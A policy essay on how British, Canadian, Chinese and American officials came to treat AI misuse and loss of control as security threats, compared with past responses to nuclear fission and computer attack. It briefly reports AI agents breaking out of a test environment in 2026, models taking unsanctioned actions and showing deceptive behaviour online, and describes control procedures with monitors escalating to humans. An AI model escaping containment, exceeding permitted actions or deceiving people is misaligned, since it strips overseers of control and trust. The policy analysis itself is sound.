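In June 2023 only one of the roughly 1,500 staff in Britain's technology department was a frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new team inside the department, reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce deep access to their models. It argued that without a neutral tester, companies would be "marking their own homework".

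The Taskforce's advisory board was unusually mixed, with members who had spent years on the problem of controlling AI and others who held senior posts in British intelligence and security. It included Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, the former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. The Taskforce also worked with ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The board's membership shows that AI safety researchers had access to government, but not that officials agreed with them, and boards of this kind can meet rarely.

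The team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. They accepted that substantial risks might arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", in a passage reproduced by the House of Lords Library. The passage covers two of the three arguments about danger but omits instability between states, which is hard to discuss in a text that rivals have to sign together. The signatories also gave up very little, since the declaration did not oblige anyone to stop anything.

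At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave examples of the risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

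The AI Now Institute argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle insisted that the UK institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

The evidence mostly supports Kyle and Hogarth. The institute's original board was full of security officials, and the institute kept two teams that work on loss of control. The control team designs procedures to stop an AI system from undermining the people in charge of it. In one such procedure, software monitors the system and passes anything suspicious to a human. The alignment team funds research and prefers methods that need little human supervision, because people won't be able to check everything a very capable system does. In December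 2025 the institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

Ministers did change their public case for the institute. They now justified it by citing dangers that police officers and soldiers already recognised, and the press release did not mention the institute's research on loss of control.

### What MI5 and GCHQ accept

Eight months later, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the subject in his annual speech on 16 October 2025. He said terrorists were already using AI for propaganda and for scouting targets, then turned to what he called the next frontier, "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said that he would choose his words carefully and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", though Insurance Journal (2025) mentioned the Terminator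 films in its report on the speech. He argued that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

McCallum gave no date or probability. He claimed that loss of control was possible and that a security service should be thinking about it. That is less than many AI researchers claim, but much more than the Pentagon's leaders were willing to say in 2026. He spoke nine months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so that incident cannot explain why MI5 took up the subject.

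Lord Fairfax quoted the warning in a question for debate in the House of Lords in January 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in December that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", which leaves his own view unclear. The government had by then accepted the argument enough to pay for tests, research and emergency planning, including a study by RAND's European branch of how to detect, report and contain a loss-of-control emergency. But it had passed no law, and had not published the binding rules for the most powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto.

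McCallum was less guarded in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, when he spoke of "the alignment problem" and said that people had no experience of facing an actor that could out-think them. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he called this "genuinely novel" and said that it deserved the attention it was getting, "including in MI5". The form of misuse he emphasised most was biological weapons, though he stressed that this danger had not yet materialised. He worried that AI might now help terrorists who had wanted such weapons for 25 years but had found them too difficult. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes him as saying that 30 years of assessing threats had left him "not easy to alarm".

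The speech also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which already houses similar centres for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports that the new centre's analysts are supposed to "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre will draw on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and GCHQ's cyber centre, and is meant partly to stop departments from giving ministers conflicting assessments. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* says ministers will still decide what to do, and gives terrorism, state threats and biological weapons as examples of the centre's subjects. All three involve human enemies, so it isn't clear how much of the centre's time will go to AI that acts on its own.

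A sceptical official should welcome the idea, because she would want true warnings sorted from false ones. AI also seems to have begun to disrupt MI5's own planning. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site relaying Politico's account, reported that MI5 has units that study what Britain's opponents might do over the next five years, and that McCallum said AI was shortening those horizons.

GCHQ's public position is closer to the American one. In a lecture at Bletchley Park in May 2026, Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" but said it also carried risks. She described China as a technology superpower and warned of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead. GCHQ had formed partnerships with frontier labs and drawn up a plan for a national cyber defence in which AI agents would work at machine speed. She ended with a call to go "as fast as we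 can, but with our eyes wide open", according to the full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

This is an argument for speed, and by using the word "unstoppable" she ruled out a pause without discussing one. But she did not claim that whoever builds the best AI wins everything, and she did not treat safety as an obstacle. She said that people have a duty to secure AI as it gains autonomy. That is difficult in practice, because a defence that works at machine speed leaves them less time to intervene.

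In response to that summer's incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, accepted that AI systems can exceed what their operators allow. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a statement that models had taken unsanctioned actions and sometimes shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

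The same agency's annual review, published on 3 November, found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible. Most successful attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses, including flaws that already had a fix, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). But at the review's launch, the centre's head, Richard Horne, spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026).

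Those two statements are consistent, because if AI lets attackers find old weaknesses much faster, the number of attacks can jump without any of them being new in kind. Investigators may not be able to tell whether an intruder used AI to prepare, which limits the finding about past attacks. The centre also thinks criminals will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

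All these statements come from agency heads and their staff, who clear what they say in public in advance and have budgets to defend. They are poor evidence of what a typical British intelligence analyst thinks, and worse evidence of what the armed forces think. The survey of 111 American professionals has faults, but there seems to be no comparable survey for Britain.

### Canada's five futures

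On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what advanced AI might do to national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

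*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, presents five futures for discussion, based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves by 2030, whether people can control it, and how many companies or states lead AI development. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the five from 30 possible combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of leaders.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
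|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025, and easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Much more capable but short of AGI; users can mostly control it | People gradually lose their place in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
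| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | The end of human control, or of humanity |

The set covers misuse, instability and loss of control, as well as a danger that gets little attention in Washington. In the American race argument, victory means a single controllable superintelligence in American hands. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the same outcome, without naming a country, as a risk of tyranny, an understandable view in a country that would not own the system.

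They also doubt that such a victory is possible, because they think human control of superintelligence is "highly unlikely", at least if superintelligence arrives soon. They included the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

The main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility that someone develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. People easily mistake this for a forecast. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a commentary on Canadian security policy, omits the word "possibility" and reports the conclusion as being that governments must prepare now for "human-level or superhuman systems within five years". Cass-Beggs and da Mota were arguing for precaution. They write that even if the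 chance were only 5 per cent, the consequences would be so large that having no plan would be irresponsible.

That reasoning is strong when the plan is cheap. A government can rehearse an emergency, or hire a few people who understand the models, for a tiny fraction of what it spends on submarines. The reasoning gives weaker support to the boldest recommendation, which is to prevent anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. A worldwide ban would be expensive to enforce and would delay whatever good AGI could do. Justifying it requires a view about how likely AGI is to go wrong, as well as a small chance that it comes soon.

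The workshop is also weak evidence about what Canadian officials believe. The organisers wrote the scenarios before the meeting and favoured extreme ones because governments neglect them. CIGI's team exists to reduce global risks from AI. The published report says its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. The Privy Council Office's part in the workshop does show that somebody near the centre of government thought the subject was worth a day of senior people's time.

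Later signs of interest fall short of policy. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's own foresight body, had lent staff to run two of the discussion groups. In February 2026 it published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI*, describing them as tools for testing assumptions rather than predictions. More than 30 members of parliament and senators from several parties have called superintelligence a national security priority, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis. Foresight studies and statements by legislators don't give any ministry money or orders, or show what the cabinet thinks.

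The Network for Strategic Analysis argues that Canada should plan for AGI and try to shape the rules while it can, precisely because it won't build AGI itself. The organisers of a later event based on the CIGI report, *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, concede that Canada lacks direct influence over the technology and propose a coalition of middle powers. But such a coalition would have little to offer the United States or China in exchange for restraint. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest drafting the foundations of an agreement now, so that the leading powers can join if they become frightened enough to want one.

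### What Chinese officials have written

China's leaders have endorsed human control of AI in several public texts. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee on cyber security issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers, and says a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The passage about AI seizing control is as direct as anything McCallum has said, though it is a short item in a long list and the framework is guidance rather than law.

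Xi's own words are harder to interpret. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". By "controllable" he may have meant that AI should obey its operators. But in Chinese policy the word often describes technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and he may have meant that, or the control the party wants over what chatbots tell people. Hegseth's "alignment" is similarly ambiguous, since it could refer to software or to committees.

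On instability, Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On misuse, the 2026 evidence is second-hand, because the plan to keep powerful models away from non-state actors was announced by Bessent, for the United States.

Chinese military writers often discuss AI, mostly as a means of fighting. Elsa Kania, an American analyst, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some of them expected a "singularity" in war. They meant the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Ordinary automation could bring that about without AGI, but readers who know the word from Silicon Valley could easily take it as a prediction of superintelligence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University later read dozens of Chinese journal articles from 2017 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The articles'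 writers worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. American officers have much the same complaints. Both studies rely on open publications, most of them older than ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese military now thinks of AGI.

Outsiders mostly have to infer whether China's leaders expect AGI soon. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had just become famous. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, but they speak for their companies, not the government. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mainly about putting AI to use, and set a target of 70 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027.

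Some foreign analysts conclude from such plans that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. The plans fit that reading, but a government that expected AGI might publish the same ones if it could not buy enough advanced chips to race for it, or if it wanted to keep its race secret. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that worry about catastrophic risks had spread from leading Chinese scientists into policy circles, but this is an inference about elite debate and doesn't establish what Xi believes. American officials who describe a Chinese race to AGI are also relying on inference. China's stated goal since 2017 has been to lead the world in AI by 2030, which it could do without building AGI.

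### Labs, testers and spies

Where AI companies are based seems to affect how governments treat rivalry. The United States can hope to win a race, and its officials talk most about winning. In Canada, which can't hope to win, the CIGI scenarios present the winner as a threat. Britain is in between, since Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. When McCallum and Keast-Butler talk about staying ahead, they mostly mean using AI better than terrorists, criminals and hostile states do.

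Where AI companies are based explains less about how governments have responded to the risk of losing control of AI. China has strong AI companies and still included this risk in an official framework. A more cynical interpretation is that China, as the country in second place, has a good reason to favour worldwide limits.

Testing gives officials evidence besides company statements. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The United States also has a testing centre, but it seems to have had little influence. The difference may be that senior security officials in Britain hear the results. GCHQ's director and the deputy national security adviser were on the institute's board from the beginning, and MI5's new centre will draw on its expertise.

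This plausibly explains why the head of MI5 talks about alignment, but the agencies may instead have joined the board because they were already worried. Closeness doesn't alarm everyone equally either, since the cyber centre that tells companies to fix their old software is part of GCHQ.

But a centre inside MI5 will presumably keep most of its work secret, so British sceptics outside government will have to trust its judgement about which warnings are bluster.

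## How governments came to accept two earlier dangers: nuclear fission and computer attack

MI5's new centre has to judge warnings about AI before anyone knows which are true. Two older warnings, about nuclear fission and about attacks on computers, are easier for historians to judge because both proved right and the records are largely open. The American government took about two and a half years to commit to atomic bomb research after physicists first approached it. It took about 31 years to set up a joint military body to defend its computers.

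### A letter, $6,000 and a slow committee

In January 1939 physicists confirmed that uranium atoms can split, or fission, and release a great deal of energy. Two months later George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Enrico Fermi, a leading physicist in the field, to meet its representatives. The Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed. Nothing else came of the meeting, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project.

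Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, then turned to Albert Einstein, whose name President Roosevelt would recognise. Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, though it was probably mostly Szilard's work (Einstein, 1939, *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt*). The letter described a nuclear chain reaction as almost certain to come soon. In such a reaction, particles called neutrons fly out of one splitting atom and split others. The letter described bombs as "much less certain". One bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and raise money, partly from private donors.

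Roosevelt responded quickly. His Advisory Committee on Uranium, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, first met on 21 October, less than 12 weeks after the date on the letter. Then the work slowed. The Army and Navy had supplied $6,000 by February 1940, and in April the committee put off any firm recommendation until it had the results of an experiment on carbon.

The caution was understandable. In *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) had himself told Briggs that nobody could yet predict whether the main experiment would work. The experiment needed perhaps 100 tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, and an officer who pictured a bomb that size had good reason to think it would be useless.

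In June 1940 President Roosevelt put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge of a new National Defense Research Committee, which took over the uranium work. Bush had his own budget and direct access to Roosevelt. The Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research* recounts that he removed the military members from the uranium committee and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from membership. The ban excluded most of the people who had raised the alarm. By November 1941 he had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

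A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed nuclear fission in May 1941. Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, listed bombs third among the military uses, after scattering radioactive material over enemy territory and powering ships. The panel did not expect bombs before 1945. It called for a strong effort over the next six months but gave no figure for how much uranium a bomb would need or how much damage it would do.

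### What the British report supplied

In March 1940, two refugee physicists in Birmingham calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) that a bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They proposed separating out uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb made of it would need far less material than anyone had thought. Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to a new government committee, later code-named MAUD, which spent over a year checking the idea.

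The MAUD Committee wrote in July 1941 that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had changed its mind. Its report answered most of the questions Einstein's letter had left open.

| | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | MAUD report, July 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a bomb possible? | Conceivable | Yes |
| Uranium needed | No figure | About 25 lb of uranium-235 |
| Effect | Might destroy a port | Equal to 1,800 tons of TNT |
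| Delivery | By boat, perhaps not by air | By an existing bomber |
| Cost | No figure | About £5 million for a plant that could supply three bombs a month |
| Date | No date | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
| Request | A go-between, ore and research money | The highest priority, and plans for a factory |

The report almost failed to reach the Americans who needed it. Oliphant flew to the United States in August, officially to discuss radar, and found that Briggs had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant told the committee to work only on the bomb, then lobbied other scientists. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* credits him with finally pushing the American effort forward. This probably gives him a little too much credit, because Bush had already received a draft by another route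 in July.

James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium until after the war. In September he told the physicists Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence why he had changed his mind: "Now you put before me plans for making a definite, highly effective weapon" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Moving Forward*, 2014). On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt's instruction came 26 months after the date on Einstein's letter, but less than three months after Bush first saw the draft.

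Bush also had the Academy's panel check the physics. Some neutrons in a lump of uranium split more atoms, while others escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so above a critical size the reaction grows by itself. In its report of 6 November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) gave the critical radius as

R = k × √(l_t × l_f)

Here l_t is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, l_f is the average distance it travels before an atom captures it, and k is roughly 1 and depends on how many new neutrons each capture releases. Nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to measure l_f properly, and plausible values for an atom's chance of capturing a fast neutron differed by a factor of six. With a shield to bounce neutrons back, two different assumptions gave radii of 3.5 and 10.5 centimetres. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the larger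 sphere needed 27 times as much uranium. The panel settled on a range of 2 to 100 kilograms.

The fiftyfold range was narrow enough for the decision, because a bomber could carry even the largest amount. The panel also noted that a bigger bomb would do more damage, so the exact size mattered little. It expected a weaker blast than the British did and thought the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, but it agreed that a bomb would work. The Academy's appendix uses a secret British calculation, so the two studies were not entirely independent, although Smyth calls them that.

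The estimates that persuaded Washington were wrong about both timing and cost. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, a year and a half later than the MAUD Committee had expected, and the project cost about $2 billion. The Academy panel's estimate in May 1941, that bombs were unlikely before 1945, was closer. But the panel's report led to only $267,000 of new money, because it offered Bush further research rather than the plan for a weapon that the British gave him.

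### Thirty years of successful break-ins

People could demonstrate the danger of computer attack almost from the start. Computer scientists discussed it publicly at a conference in 1967. Slayton (2021) writes in *What Is a Cyber Warrior* that from the late 1960s American intelligence organisations sent "tiger teams" to break into some of the best-designed systems of the day, and that the teams always succeeded. In 1983 President Reagan asked whether the events of the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, could really happen. According to U.S. Cyber Command, the Pentagon told him that something very similar had already happened in 1979.

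Slayton blames the delay mainly on how the armed forces ran their own networks. Each command bought its own systems, and by about 2000 the Navy had 28 commands doing so. The people who maintained these systems had little or no security training. Computing also counted as support work, which has less prestige than fighting and leads to fewer senior posts. In 1990 and 1991, Dutch teenagers broke into at least 34 Defense Department computers. They offered to sell Saddam Hussein what they had gained, for $1 million, but he did not accept.

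Warner recounts two more warnings in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*. Players in a 1995 RAND exercise found that much weaker states could use computers to attack American pipelines and power grids. In 1996, the Pentagon's science board warned of a "tunnel of vulnerability".

Then, from 9 to 13 June 1997, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, with equipment and software that anyone could obtain. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reports that the attackers seriously degraded the military's command systems. One of their leaders said later that they had the defenders on the run by the third day and had used only about 30 per cent of what they could have done. The defenders also couldn't tell whether they faced criminals or a foreign state, so they didn't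 know whether the police or the armed forces should respond. (Much of this account comes from the attacking team's leaders, who have campaigned for years to have the records declassified and think the exercise deserves more attention.)

Early in 1998 real intruders broke into military networks, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise, and the Pentagon again struggled to organise a response. Investigators traced the attack to teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The same year, administrators noticed a series of intrusions, later named Moonlight Maze, in which someone took large amounts of sensitive but unclassified information. In December 1998 the Pentagon created a joint task force to defend its networks.

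Even then the services quarrelled over it. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force* (2019) show that the Navy resisted giving the task force automatic authority over other units' systems during an attack, and objected to a draft charter that gave both top jobs to the Air Force. Over the next six years the Pentagon renamed the task force, moved it between commands and split it into separate bodies for attack and defence.

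In 2008 someone in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military computer, and a worm spread to classified networks. CHDS quotes William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, as saying, "Up to that point, we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated." Lynn stressed that the worm was relatively unsophisticated, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which began work on 21 May 2010, almost 13 years after Eligible Receiver and 43 years after the 1967 conference.

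The 2008 Pentagon breach sped up an existing move towards a merged command. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* recalls that senior officers were already considering such a command before the breach. Warner, who was Cyber Command's historian, adds that modest successes by the two existing bodies helped to convince Gates. This record partly supports Slayton's doubts about the way officials like to tell this history, as a series of wake-up calls. She traces that version to insiders in the 1990s who wanted more attention for their field.

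### Five conditions

Five conditions could plausibly lead doubtful officials to act: a quantified estimate, a demonstration on the institution's own systems, a trusted insider, a rival that officials believe is ahead, and an office responsible for the problem. A condition looks important if it was missing while a government hesitated and present when the government acted.

By that test, the quantified estimate was decisive for fission. Conant wanted to shelve the subject until he heard definite plans. But the Pentagon acted on computer attack when nobody had a credible estimate of the likelihood or cost of a crippling attack. Its response teams used statistics showing an exponential rise in break-ins to ask for money, but the number of computers on the internet was also growing exponentially, so the figures couldn't show that any one machine was in more danger.

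Demonstrations were the main reason officials accepted the danger of computer attack, but the fission project won approval without one. According to Roff (2019), in *Making the Jitterbug Work*, Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1941 that Oliphant thought the authorities would never back a large project until someone had seen the heat of a chain reaction. Oliphant was wrong, since Roosevelt gave his approval 14 months before Fermi produced the first chain reaction. The effect of the computer demonstrations depended heavily on who saw them. The tiger teams of the 1970s had proved much the same thing as Eligible Receiver, but mainly to computer specialists, whereas Eligible Receiver disrupted systems that commanders depended on. Even so, officials seem to have learned only what each demonstration showed them, because they went on trusting the classified networks for another 11 years.

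Trusted insiders helped make the argument in both cases. Einstein's fame was enough to get a committee, but getting a programme took Bush, who could bring a plan directly to the president. The Air Force's early advocates of computer warfare included Walter Rhoads, a fighter pilot, whom other pilots were likely to take more seriously than a technician. John Campbell, the general who ran the Joint Staff's response to computer attacks in 1997, became the first commander of the new task force. But insiders have to be persuaded themselves before they can persuade their superiors. Bush had access to Roosevelt from June 1940, but did not ask for a much larger effort until the British report convinced him more than a year later.

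Fear of a rival mattered less in both cases than one would expect from the argument that AI is a race. Einstein wrote about German uranium in 1939 and again in March 1940, and Compton's panel warned in May 1941 against letting an enemy get there first, but spending stayed small throughout. The fear became powerful only once a bomb looked feasible, when Conant concluded that "we must do it first". Germany never came close to building one. In the 1997 computer attack exercise, the imaginary attackers were North Korea, Iran and Cuba. None of them was ahead of the United States in computing, and the Pentagon was alarmed because an attacker didn't need to be.

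Making one office responsible for a danger can help or do harm. Briggs's committee was responsible for uranium for almost two years, and its chairman kept the most important evidence in his safe. Other officials could assume that the matter was in hand. In the Pentagon, where nobody had been responsible for computer defence, the change in opinion led to the task force, whose work then led to further change by giving Gates something to build on. The offices that made a difference had money, access to senior leaders and people who wanted the job done.

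Both histories also share a pattern that is not among the five: a separate source confirmed the decisive evidence within months. The Academy's panel checked the British calculation, and Solar Sunrise repeated in real life what Eligible Receiver had shown in an exercise. This pattern is easier to explain than most of the others, since an official who doubts one alarming finding can blame the people who produced it, and a second finding from elsewhere removes that excuse. However, anyone can find a pattern of this kind in two cases after the fact.

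### What acceptance led to

Governments did not respond to either danger mainly by trying to reduce it. Frisch and Peierls foresaw that a bomb would probably kill many civilians, and thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They still recommended building one as a counter-threat to a German bomb. By March 1942 Roosevelt was telling Bush that time was "very much of the essence". Three years later Szilard again asked Einstein for an introduction, so that he could discuss bomb policy with the cabinet. Roosevelt died before the letter reached him.

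The Pentagon likewise most readily accepted the parts of computer security that resembled fighting. Slayton finds that attacking networks and hunting intruders gained the status of combat, while updating software and managing passwords remained low-status work. Yet Air Force investigators reported in 1999 that most of the previous year's serious intrusions resulted from failures to follow security rules or act on warnings. They could definitely classify only 13 per cent as unpreventable. A defence ministry warned of a new danger is likely to ask first how it can use the danger itself.

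### How far the comparison goes

Two cases are a small sample, and both were chosen because the warnings proved right. The five conditions show what persuades governments, but false warnings can meet them too. The false alarm over a missile gap met all of them except a demonstration. That is some reason to trust demonstrations more than the other four conditions, although a staged demonstration can also mislead.

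Fission also had a physical theory that let a few people calculate by hand the size of a bomb nobody had built. No equation gives the size at which an AI system would escape human control. Researchers can measure trends in what models do, but a trend is much weaker evidence about an unfamiliar event than the formula for R was. In this respect AI is closer to computer attack, which officials learned about from tests and accidents. The AI break-outs of 2026 are the same kind of evidence.

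The government also owned or controlled the relevant technology in both earlier cases. Roosevelt could decide whether there would be an American bomb, because no company would spend $2 billion to build its own. The Joint Chiefs could order an attack on the Pentagon's networks and then order repairs, because the networks were theirs. The most advanced AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies.

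## What the events of 2026 changed

Private companies own the most advanced models, so the American government learned of most of 2026's surprises from those companies. Each surprise could change what officials believed, what they said in public, and the rules and budgets they controlled, but not always together. An official may sign an order she thinks pointless because the president wants it, or may be badly frightened but have no money to spend on the problem.

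Official doubt had been strong only a few months earlier. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 after extravagant promises, and it disappointed many users. Two White House advisers took this as evidence about AI in general. David Sacks, the president's lead adviser on AI, said the forecasts of doom had been wrong. According to Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of an article in MIT Technology Review, Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively disproved it. One launch was weak evidence for such a broad claim, and GPT-5 had achieved the best results on standard tests. The next model that alarmed Washington was made by a different company.

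### Claude Mythos and the return of pre-release testing

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Roughly 50 companies received access. When Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

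The government's behaviour was almost the only evidence the public had of what officials believed, but it was decent evidence. An official who thought Mythos was a marketing stunt would have had no reason to keep it from 70 more companies. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

The same administration had talked differently a year before. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an "atmosphere of fear". When the AI Safety Institute was renamed that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said national security had for too long been a cover for censorship and regulation. Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI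 agreed to give Lutnick's department early access to new models, and the White House was discussing a formal government review before release.

Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concluded that the administration had come to see that the safety worries were more than hand-wringing. The facts support the narrower conclusion that officials came to believe a model could be dangerous in the hands of a hacker. That is an argument about misuse, and their reported objections to wider access did not involve Mythos acting on its own. "Return" also exaggerates a little, since the renamed institute had kept testing models by agreement with the companies, and the new arrangements were agreements too.

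The change in belief did not produce a consistent policy. One group of officials was phasing Anthropic's models out of government over six months because of the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, while another was trying to get Mythos to more agencies.

### The June order and memorandum

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks had left his White House post by then, and his intervention suggests that some people remained unconvinced after Mythos.

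The order that Trump signed on 2 June was weaker than the draft, which had given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

The order gave a group of agencies led by the NSA 60 days to write classified tests of how well models can hack, and to decide how good a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides which models meet that standard. The developer of such a model can choose to let the government examine it before release. Selected partners also get early access so that they can repair critical infrastructure before attackers have the same model. The order rules out any licence requirement,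 and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls it "light-touch".

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body. This helps because the NSA employs people who can tell whether a model hacks well, but the agency also wants such models for its own operations. Since the tests are classified, a sceptical officer without the right clearance learns nothing from them.

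Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which replaced President Biden's memorandum of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a turn from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while the Arms Control Association saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the order and the memorandum together. Both are partly right. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum told agencies to get the best models to their staff without delay, but also to guard those models and the data centres that run them against foreign theft. It also kept oversight rules on privacy, reliability and accountability, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, though its caution was mostly about who else might obtain American AI.

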